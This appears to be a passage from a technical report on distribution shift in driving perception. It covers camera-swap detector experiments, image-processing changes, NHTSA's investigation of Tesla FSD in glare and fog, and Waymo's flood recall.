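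They trained six published detectors on 700 scenes and tested them on 150 scenes from two other simulated towns. The detectors estimate where objects are in three-dimensional space. The table gives their mAP as a percentage, using the definition from nuScenes, a public driving data set. Under this definition, a detection is correct only if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, measured on the ground. All three columns show tests on the subcompact's cameras.

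| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images converted to the subcompact's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Average | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

The detectors lost 18.5 points on average when they moved from the SUV to the subcompact, and about 21 in the opposite direction. The subcompact's lower cameras have a slightly worse view because parked cars hide more of the street, but that alone cannot explain a loss in both directions. Detectors trained and tested on the same cameras scored 3.4 points higher on the SUV, a difference that retraining cannot recover.

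Scores on the old cameras did not predict scores on the new ones. On the SUV, StreamPETR scored 57.5 and BEVFormer-S 59.5, close enough that a developer might have chosen between them by how much computing each needed. On the subcompact, their scores differed by more than 31 points.

Geometry explains much of the loss. Suppose the SUV's camera is 1.6 metres above the road and the subcompact's is 1.1 metres. A network that judges distance by the angle below the horizon, and still assumes the SUV's camera height, will estimate that a pedestrian 20 metres away is 20 × 1.6/1.1 = 29 metres away. In the experiment, the average position error of the detections rose from 0.60 to 0.94 metres.

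The slipped bracket in the previous section had a similar effect, but there the stored mounting angles were wrong. CamShift follows the nuScenes format, which supplies the correct calibration with every image, and most of the detectors still lost a lot of accuracy. BEVFormer lost the least. It divides the ground around the vehicle into a fixed grid and uses the calibration to look up which pixels show each cell, so a different camera position changes which pixels it reads but not the grid. StreamPETR, PETR and DETR3D keep a list of candidate objects and repeatedly correct their positions. Embacher and colleagues suspect that these correction steps overfit to the training cameras.

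*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which runs published detectors on the camera sets of other real vehicles, found signs of such overfitting inside the networks. Part of their internal image features depends only on a pixel's position, mainly its row. The same row pattern appears with real images from nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft. The paper also found that detectors with a memory of earlier images depend on how often they write to it. Correcting only the time stamps recovered little of the lost accuracy, whereas writing every half second recovered most of it. A replacement camera with a higher frame rate could therefore make such a detector less accurate even if every image were perfect.

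### Converting old recordings

The Mercedes-Benz team recovered part of the loss without driving the subcompact, as the last column of the table shows. For each SUV scene, they trained a neural network to represent the street in three dimensions, then used it to render the images that the lower cameras would have taken. Detectors trained on these images lost 7.8 points on average instead of 18.5.

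The conversion takes about 1.5 hours of training per scene, so 700 scenes need about 1,050 hours, or six weeks on one machine like the team's. It also needs human-checked boxes around the moving objects. The team tested it only in simulation, where the calibration is exact and only the camera positions differ.

A control experiment shows why BEVDet gained almost nothing from the conversion. The team re-rendered the SUV's images from the same viewpoint, trained the detectors on those and tested them on the original images. Five detectors lost between 4 and 6 points, but BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6, although no camera had moved. The rendered images differed from the originals only in small losses of detail and other traces of rendering, so BEVDet is evidently sensitive to camera position and also to changes in an image's appearance, such as those a new image processor makes.

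### From light to the network's input

*FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps of an image signal processor (ISP) and notes that engineers designed them to produce images for people, and that errors and lost information accumulate along the way. With the optics in front and compression behind, a replacement can alter the image at any of these stages:

| Stage | What it does | What a replacement can change |
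|---|---|---|
| Lens | Projects the scene onto the sensor | Size of objects in pixels, sharpness near the edges |
| Sensor chip | Turns light into raw values | Noise in the dark, response to each colour |
| Demosaicing | Calculates the missing colours at each pixel | Fine edges, such as cables and distant poles |
| White balance and colour correction | Adjusts colours so that grey surfaces look grey | Hue of signals and brake lights |
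| Denoising | Smooths random variation | Faint texture at night |
| Tone mapping and gamma correction | Fits a wide range of brightness into a few hundred levels | Contrast in shadows and highlights |
| Sharpening | Exaggerates edges | Bright and dark fringes around objects |
| Compression | Discards detail that people rarely notice | Patterns at the borders of pixel blocks |

Changing the lens changes the distances a network estimates from object size. An object of height H at distance Z appears h = f × H/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,800, a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 50 metres appears 61 pixels tall. If the replacement lens has a 10% longer focal length, the pedestrian appears 67 pixels tall, and a network that still assumes the old focal length will estimate about 45 metres. A 10% shorter focal length gives about 56 metres, which is the more dangerous error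 because the pedestrian is closer than estimated. CamShift does not include this effect, because its lenses stayed the same.

Sensor chips differ in how much light each pixel collects. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly, typically by the square root of the average. If a dark coat sends an average of 100 photons to each pixel of the old chip, the variation is 10, or a tenth of the signal. A newer chip with pixels half as wide collects 25 photons in each, and the variation is 5, or a fifth of the signal. The newer camera has four times as many pixels, but each is noisier at night. Averaging blocks of four pixels removes the difference but loses the added resolution.

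A firmware update can change the image even when the hardware stays the same. Suppose the old gamma correction raises each brightness, as a share of the maximum, to the power 1/2.2, and the new one uses 1/1.8. A pedestrian's coat at 2% of the maximum and a road at 4% come out as levels 43 and 59 (of 255) under the old version, and as 29 and 43 under the new one, so the road now has the coat's old value. A person sees a slightly darker picture in which the pedestrian is still obvious. A network that relies on the contrast between coat and road also loses little, since the difference only shrinks from 16 levels to 14, but one that relies partly on absolute brightness may lose much more. The developer usually does not know which kind of network the training produced.

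*Dem2TA* (2026) describes several research systems that train the image processing jointly with the detector or let the detector's results control the processing settings. This can improve detection, but a supplier can then no longer update either part alone.

### Experiments with real camera settings

The ideal experiment would run a fixed driving model behind two real image processors on the same road. The closest laboratory work with a real camera uses object classifiers. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a data set made by displaying 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them with the room lights on and off, at varying gain, shutter speed and aperture. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, correctly named the object in 86.3% of the original pictures, 32.2% of the photographs taken with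 automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken at the best manual settings. The largest model tested fell only from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure. The best settings for the models sometimes produced pictures so pale that people struggled to recognise the object.

Training a network with strong artificial distortions raised its score on a benchmark of artificial distortions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its score on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. For a network trained without either kind of distortion, adding real photographs taken at varied camera settings to the training data raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8%. A developer who prepares for a new camera with image-editing filters alone may therefore improve a network's robustness score without improving its performance on the road.

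The size of these losses depends on the laboratory set-up. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, introduced Lens, which takes several photographs at different settings and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. On photographs of printed pictures, Lens raised the average accuracy of twelve models from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the pictures and photographed them with another camera in four arrangements. Automatic exposure then did about as well as Lens, leading by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but Lens had led by 20 points on the original photographs of those pictures. The original automatic exposures were darker and blurrier than the new ones.

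Twenty pictures are too few to show that automatic exposure is better, but enough to show that a 20-point advantage need not carry over to another camera and room. Enlarging the printed picture had an even larger effect, raising accuracy with automatic exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%. Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment with the screen, so ResNet-50's 32.2% stands, but it probably reflects one camera's automatic exposure as much as automatic exposure in general. Exposure still matters, because choosing the best setting for each picture in hindsight would have gained 8 to 25 points in the new arrangements.

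For driving models, the evidence comes from altered images. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) changed the camera images of lane-keeping and cruise-control systems on two test platforms, Udacity and Donkey Car. With altered white balance, the success rate was 94% on Udacity and 92% on Donkey Car. With the colour removed, it was 66% on Udacity and 88% on Donkey Car. The same alteration can therefore affect one model much more than another.

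*RawVLA* (2026) ran similar tests on models that control robot arms. Cutting the images to 16 levels per colour, which causes obvious banding, left one model's success rate at 89.5%, against 89.1% for the originals. Darkening the images by seven stops, to 1/128 of their brightness, reduced it to 1.5%. These results may not carry over to cars, but the first suggests that judging a new image processor by eye can be misleading, because a change that is obvious to a person can be harmless to the model's performance.

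### Changes that people overlook

The opposite error, in which people see no difference but the network's output changes, is more dangerous. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. They then tested whether each encoder could match one photograph, the query, to the photograph of the same subject from the other camera. Some encoders were almost perfect when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the match. Success could fall below 85% when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, because the encoder ranked a picture of a different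 object above the match.

In a further test, 95% of each image was covered so that the encoders could hardly recognise the subject. A simple classifier using the encoders' output could still identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance, in some cases over 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine brands.

These traces lowered accuracy only slightly when Ramos and colleagues gave all the training images one compression level and all the test images another. Accuracy changed greatly when the processing was correlated with the answer, for example when only the images of wrong answers shared the test image's compression level. A carmaker can create such a correlation by accident if its daytime data comes from an old camera and it fills a gap in its night data with a new one. The network may then use the new camera's traces as evidence of darkness, headlights and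 fewer pedestrians, which would be false when that camera films a busy street at noon. To avoid this, the carmaker has to record day and night with both cameras.

Encoders trained with strong artificial variation retained fewer traces of the camera. Retraining on a modest amount of new data can also help. In *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), a network that estimates image quality became less reliable after the denoising method changed, especially at high ISO. A short round of further training on the new images restored most of its accuracy. Estimating image quality is easier than finding pedestrians, so this result is only a rough guide to how much retraining a driving model would need.

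### Camera generations in service

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai, is one of the few fielded systems whose maker publishes changes to its cameras and image processing. It runs on a device that owners mount behind the windscreen. Until early 2025, the device's graphics processor turned the raw camera data into images. In openpilot v0.9.8, the company moved this work to the device's dedicated image processor, which cut power use by half a watt and freed computing time for larger driving models. The company kept the same processing steps and judged the new images indistinguishable from the old.

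The same release contained a new driving model and a new driver-monitoring model. The company may well have tested the new images separately, but the release notes give no detection or driving scores before and after the change. If drivers had noticed a difference afterwards, their reports alone could not have shown whether the images or the models had caused it. The company adds recordings from new devices to the training data in a later step. Openpilot v0.10.3 included a driver-monitoring model trained partly on recordings from the newer comma four device, and an earlier release included one trained partly on recordings from the comma three.

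Waymo cut the number of cameras on its robotaxi from 29 in the fifth generation to 13 in the sixth, a much larger change than the move from SUV to subcompact in CamShift. No manufacturer appears to have published how much accuracy an unchanged model lost when a supplier substituted a part in cars already on the road, and no such case is on record for a learned component in an aircraft or a train.

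Aircraft operators strictly control parts, but an interchangeable part usually has to match the original in form, fit and function. A new sensor chip with the same dimensions, connector and resolution could pass this test for a camera that displays images to a pilot. For a landing system with a learned component, the specification would also have to include the noise, colour response and tone curve of the training images.

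### Recording with both cameras before the change

The operator or manufacturer decides when to install a new camera or firmware version, but does not control changes in sun, mud or traffic law. A fleet-wide update can raise e, the share of encounters outside the tested conditions, from 0 to 100% overnight. Whoever is responsible for the update can test the model on the new images beforehand and install the update on ten vehicles first.

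The cheapest test is to mount the old and new cameras side by side, drive a few thousand kilometres and run the unchanged model on both recordings. Engineers need to check by hand only the encounters in which the two outputs differ, because the others do not affect the difference in error rate. Suppose the outputs differ in 20 of 10,000 encounters, and the model was wrong with the new camera in 15 of them and with the old one in 5. If the cameras were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The error rate in this sample is higher with the new camera by (15 − 5)/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. With separate drives for each camera, the engineers would have to label every encounter, and differences in traffic and weather could hide the effect.

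Two cameras cannot occupy the same place, so a nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. *Sensor2Sensor* (2026) shows that paired recording is practical on a real vehicle. It used an extra camera, fixed near the bumper of an autonomous vehicle and synchronised with the vehicle's eight regular views, to check a network that generates the eight views from the single one. The scores measure how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, but a detector may still respond differently to them.

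Firmware updates allow an even better comparison if the vehicle stores the raw sensor values, because engineers can run them through the old and new image processing and obtain two images of exactly the same moment. Storing these values takes a lot of space, about 1.3 terabytes an hour for an 8-megapixel camera with 12 bits per pixel and 30 images a second. Replay cannot fully test an update that changes how the processor measures brightness. In many cameras, that measurement sets the exposure of the next image, so the update would have led to different raw values, which only a new drive can record.

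Paired drives have to include the conditions most demanding for the image processing, such as night, tunnel exits and low sun. They also have to include several examples of each camera, since one unit may be unusually good. The manufacturer needs to keep a stock of the old cameras, or it will have nothing to compare with when the third generation arrives. If a supplier switches to another sensor chip under the same part number, the manufacturer won't know to schedule a paired drive, so the purchase contract should require notice of any change to the chip or its firmware. The factory can also photograph a chart of grey and coloured squares with a few cameras from every delivery and compare the pixel values with those from the cameras that recorded the training data.

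## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

In 2021 Tesla stopped using radar. New cars came without it, and a software update switched it off in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people drive with their eyes too. The noise argument has some merit. Car radars then located objects only roughly, and a bridge or metal sign could return an echo much like that of a stopped car. Ignoring such echoes prevented needless braking, but it also made the software miss some real obstacles.

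Tesla's most advanced driver assistance, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone. It steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD warns the driver in time when the cameras can no longer see the road properly.

### Nine crashes

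On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles after receiving four crash reports under a federal order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the opening document, describes cars that entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged and then crashed. One of them, a 2021 Model Y, killed a pedestrian. The other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com.

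On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and 3,203,754 vehicles, a total that now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

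The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. The agency had already opened a separate audit, described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The nine crashes also can't be converted into a crash rate, because the number of miles driven with FSD in fog or glare is not public.

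The agency also narrowed the alleged defect between the two stages. In 2024 it was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, a phrase that could cover braking, steering or other responses. By 2026 it was a failure to detect that the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver.

### The degradation detection system

When Tesla stopped using radar, it developed software to detect when camera visibility was too poor, and installed it on new and existing cars through an update. NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system. It matters because FSD relies on the driver as its backup, and a driver who has watched the car drive well for an hour may not realise that it no longer is.

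In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect them or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

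A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres a second and needs about 55 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds therefore needs 97 metres in total. A driver who first has to look up and understand the situation may take 4 seconds to react, and then needs 166 metres. If fog hides a stationary car from the cameras until it is closer than that, the system must warn the driver in response to the fog, before it can detect the car.

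Tesla began to develop an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the new version, if installed, "may have affected" 3 of the 9 crashes, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The update would not have changed the other six. With so few cases, the share is very uncertain. If the nine were a random sample, the update might affect anywhere from about 7% to 70% of such crashes.

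Tesla offers a second remedy for glare. In April 2025 it told investors that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the improved detection system or which cars had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A silent yellow symbol annoys drivers less, but it is also less likely to get the attention of a driver who is looking elsewhere and needs the 4 seconds. NHTSA also asked about 15 public statements, including Musk's that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to a video about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sun.

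Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The chronology in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which runs to mid-October 2026, lists neither a recall over visibility nor an end to the case.

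### What glare does to an image

The sun is only about half a degree wide, or some 17 pixels in a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels over 120 degrees. Most of the image degradation comes from stray light, which the lens, the windscreen and any dirt on them scatter as haze across the rest of the picture.

Suppose each pixel showing the road collects 2,000 electrons during an exposure, and each pixel showing a dark car collects 400. The car is then 80% darker than the road. If stray light adds 8,000 electrons to both, the values become 10,000 and 8,400, and the car is only 16% darker. The car can still be distinguished in the data, because the difference is still 1,600 electrons and the random variation in each pixel is only about 100 (the square root of 10,000). But a processor that compresses the image into a few hundred brightness levels may leave very little of that difference.

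Saturation is worse because it erases the difference between the road and the car. If each pixel can hold only 8,000 electrons, the saturated pixels for both read 8,000. The camera can shorten the exposure to prevent this, but then the shaded parts of the scene receive too little light.

If "direct photon-counting" means that the network reads the sensor's raw values, as the name suggests, Tesla's claim is plausible when the sensor records a difference in brightness that the image processor might discard. Software cannot recover a difference that the sensor did not record, so the claim cannot hold in that case. NHTSA asked how far the feature "mitigates or eliminates" glare, and on which cars. The answer probably depends on the sensor, and Tesla has used several generations of cameras.

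### Fog and dust

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own, because the droplets scatter daylight into the camera. If fog scatters a fraction β of the light per metre, a share e^(−βd) of the object's light arrives from distance d, and scattered daylight replaces the rest. The contrast between the object and the foggy background therefore falls to

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast at close range. Meteorologists define visibility V roughly as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3/V.

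| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m (the usual limit for calling it fog) | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | practically 0 |

Contrast in fog falls exponentially with distance, so a better camera sees only slightly farther. If the fog is so bright that each pixel collects 5,000 electrons, the count varies randomly by about 70. A dark car at a distance equal to the visibility differs from the fog by about 200 electrons per pixel, which is easy to measure. At twice that distance the difference is 10 electrons, well below the random variation. The inattentive driver above needed 166 metres, and at that distance fog with 100 metres of visibility leaves less than 1% of the contrast.

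Dust follows the same law but comes in clouds. A plume from a ploughed field may be 40 metres thick with a visibility of 30 metres inside it, which removes 98% of the contrast of a vehicle behind it but leaves the road in front clear. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car 200 metres from the plume reaches it in 7 seconds. A check that only measures the sharpness of the current image would raise no alarm until the car was almost inside, so the software has to recognise the plume as something that may hide a vehicle.

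Radar is largely unaffected by fog. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the diameter of a typical droplet, and pass through with little scattering. Fog weakens lidar much as it weakens visible light, because lidar uses infrared light with a wavelength shorter than a droplet's diameter. Jalopnik incorrectly credits lidar with radar's ability to see through fog.

### Darkness, and what track tests have measured

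At night the car relies on its headlights, whose light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian at 100 metres receives a sixteenth of the light that reaches one at 25 metres. This makes the random variation in each pixel four times as large relative to the signal for the farther pedestrian, who also covers a sixteenth as many pixels.

NHTSA leaves ordinary darkness out of its definition of reduced visibility, treating it as something headlights can overcome. Other evidence suggests that headlights are not always enough. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared crash records and found that automatic pedestrian braking reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

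In January 2025 the institute published a controlled test in which three cars drove at night towards a dummy crossing the road in black, white or reflective clothing. A Subaru with two cameras avoided the dummy in all but one run. A Honda and a Mazda, which combine a camera with radar, hit it in more than four runs out of five. Reflective strips did not help them, possibly because bright strips on a dark background break up the human outline. The test shows that a car with radar can still fail to detect a pedestrian, but the cars also differed in software, so it can't establish whether cameras are better than radar.

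In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for comparable figures for its cars, namely the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sun. If Tesla supplied them, they could be compared directly with the stopping distances above.

### Why a blank picture looks like an empty road

If a car ahead fades into the fog, its score falls below the threshold, and the output is the same as for an empty road.

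A simplified detector shows how this happens. Many networks turn the evidence for an object, z, into a score 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and developers often set the starting value of z so that a featureless patch scores about 0.01. Suppose the evidence grows in proportion to the contrast c, so that z = −4.6 + 7.6c. At full contrast the car scores 0.95. With 47% of the contrast it scores 0.26, with 22% it scores 0.05, and with 5% it scores 0.015. The last score is close to that of bare asphalt, so it would read as an almost certainly clear road rather than as doubt about whether a car is there. Real networks rescale contrast internally, which delays the decline but also amplifies the noise.

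The low score was right in the training data. Suppose 20% of images contain a car within 100 metres, and in clear air such a car looks like empty road only once in 200 cases. The probability that an empty-looking road hides a car is then 0.2 × 0.005 / (0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8), or about 1 in 800. In dense fog every road looks empty, so the probability rises to 1 in 5. A detector that learned the 1 in 800 figure and applies it in dense fog underestimates the probability by a factor of 160, and the error cannot be detected from its score.

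Labeling can worsen the problem. People can't mark cars they can't see in foggy images, so the network learns to treat dense grey as empty road. Developers can correct this by carrying labels back from later frames, where the car is visible, or by taking them from a radar on the recording vehicle.

### Common conditions and the idea of a shift

The conditions in the nine crashes, such as glare from a low sun, all existed before Tesla trained its first network. NHTSA's phrase "common roadway conditions" suggests that the agency sees a weakness the cars had from the start rather than a change in their surroundings.

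The test from the first section is whether the input belonged to the approved conditions on the day of approval. No US authority approves an operational design domain for a car, and Tesla's public description of where FSD works sets almost no limits. If the company's statements define the domain, glare and fog were inside it from the first day, and a failure there is a defect or part of the accepted error rate. If the domain is what Tesla tested, the same crashes may come from a covariate shift, if customers met more fog than the test data contained, or from a support gap, if the data contained no dust plumes.

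Tesla did cause one shift, through a software update that stopped cars with radar from using it. Tesla had trained the new software for cameras alone, so the old test results no longer applied to any encounter, in fog or in sunshine. One question in the July letter is whether Tesla repeated its tests in poor visibility before that change.

### Data, sensors or self-check

A shortage of recordings is the least likely explanation. Tesla has claimed its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so if only one mile in 10,000 is foggy, they cover about 20,000 foggy miles a day. A shortage of correctly labelled examples is more plausible, given the labelling limits Tesla described. NHTSA asked how many images of fog, glare and dust the company used to train and test two versions of its detection software, and how often each version missed a degraded image or raised a false alarm.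 If almost none of the images showed dust, data management failed, but if many did and the software still missed it, more data of the same kind would probably not help.

The case against relying on cameras alone is that radar works best in the situation that recurs in the investigation, when cameras lose sight of a vehicle ahead in fog or glare. Radar is weaker at detecting pedestrians and stationary cars, so it might not have saved the pedestrian who died. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage, Tesla's engineers had reportedly warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. The summary also reports that Musk later conceded privately that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but held that no good enough radar was available.

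The best-known evidence is an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla handed it over during the first stage, and NHTSA now wants the test records and correspondence behind it, a request that Electrek (2026) singled out as the most striking in the letter. The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly notes that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

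The evidence against the self-check is the strongest because it does not depend on documents that remain secret. The warnings came too late or not at all, and Tesla estimated that its improved version might have affected a third of the known crashes. The choice of sensors made this failure more likely. With radar, the software could have checked for cars that the radar detected but the cameras missed. With cameras alone, the system has to detect poor visibility from the camera images, and whatever hides a car may also hide the evidence that something is hidden. Such a check can still work if it measures how far the lane markings remain visible and compares that distance with the car's stopping distance. It can also slow the car, as a careful human driver would, instead of only alerting the driver.

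If a check for poor visibility is so sensitive that FSD hands back control whenever the sun is low, drivers will stop using FSD or learn to ignore the alerts. NHTSA asked Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to state how many real hazards the system missed as a result.

Because the alleged defect now concerns only detection and warning, Tesla could satisfy the agency by improving its software, without adding radar. That would also be the cheapest remedy, since an update cannot add radar to a car built without it. An earlier recall suggests that an update may not be enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent. Four months later, after crashes in cars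 that had the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November 2026. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that Tesla promises better adaptation to bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical interventions by drivers, but has not explained how it calculated the figure. An average over all driving would in any case be weak evidence of improvement in fog. If 1% of interventions happen in fog, a version that removes 96% of all interventions could still leave all of those in fog.

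## Waymo's flood recall and driving through the seasons

When fog or glare obscures the view of Tesla's cameras, a person in the driver's seat can still brake. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so its software has to both recognise a dangerous road and stop. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, without passengers, slowed down but drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the water washed the car into Salado Creek. Earlier that month, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the same city.

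Waymo restricted its service that day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The defect, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be impassable. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system, the oldest dating from March 2022. The company estimated that all of them had the defect.

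The interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the conditions under which the cars may operate. Waymo said it had limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). In the formula from the first section, this lowers e, the share of encounters outside the tested conditions, but does not change r_out, the error rate in those encounters. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

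### From detecting water to stopping

A driverless car that meets a flooded lane has to detect the water, judge whether it can get through, choose a response and carry it out in time. By Waymo's account, the San Antonio car detected the water. It probably also had enough time to respond. At 40 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road stops within 40 metres, and this one had already begun to slow. The failure was therefore probably in judging whether it could get through or in choosing a response.

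The judgement is hard because muddy water looks much the same in a photograph whether it is 5 or 60 centimetres deep. A 2.2-tonne car with a watertight floor 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, 17 centimetres above the road, would float once the water rose 26 centimetres above the floor, or 43 centimetres above the road. A current can push even a slow-moving car away in shallower water, because the tyres lose grip as the water begins to lift the car.

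A car with a three-dimensional map of the dry road can estimate the depth of floodwater. Still water is level, so if the road slopes down at 4% from the water's edge, the water is 60 centimetres deep 15 metres in. The estimate fails if the flood has washed away the road, and it is less reliable in a strong current.

The choice depends on costs as well as on depth. If p is the probability that the lane is impassable, C_flood the harm from driving into a flood and C_stop the harm from stopping in traffic, stopping is better when

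p > C_stop / C_flood.

If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping, the car should stop when the probability of a flood reaches 0.1%. Stopping is more harmful on a fast road, because a following driver may hit the stationary car, so a planner built this way would need stronger evidence before it stopped. That could explain why the defect affected only faster roads, but this is conjecture, as Waymo left the field for the cause empty in its report.

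Image data alone would not have exposed the defect. If the perception component found the water in 99% of labelled pictures of flooded lanes, the San Antonio encounter would count among its successes, but the car could still drive into the water every time the speed limit was 40. A picture does not show what the car did next, and the label "flooded lane" does not specify whether the car should stop. Playing recorded drives back to the software only partly solves this, because the recorded car's movements are fixed. Engineers need a simulation or a test track, where the software's choices determine whether the car ends up in the water.

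The case therefore fits the definitions of distribution shift awkwardly. Floods were rare in Waymo's driving, and a new service in a flood-prone city made them more common, which is a shift in the inputs. But the "approved scope of operation" mentioned in Waymo's filing included the flooded road until 20 April. By the test in the first section, the failure was a defect exposed by the shift.

### Atlanta, San Antonio again and San Francisco

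On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, storms flooded streets in Atlanta. AJC (2026), the city's daily newspaper, reported that a Waymo carrying its videographer Rachael Knudsen got stuck three times. It pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, although the left-hand lane had less water and cars there were getting through more easily.

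Another Waymo, without passengers, got stuck and had to be recovered. The next day the company halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, while San Antonio had been without passenger service since April. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville.

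The interim remedy in the recall report changes where and when the cars drive. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* concluded that a software patch had failed and blamed the San Antonio crash on the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water, but neither claim appears in the report. The remedy fell short in Atlanta. Waymo told AJC that the streets there flooded before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are one input to Waymo's weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently did not keep the cars off the streets in time. AJC also asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no forecast covers, and Waymo did not answer.

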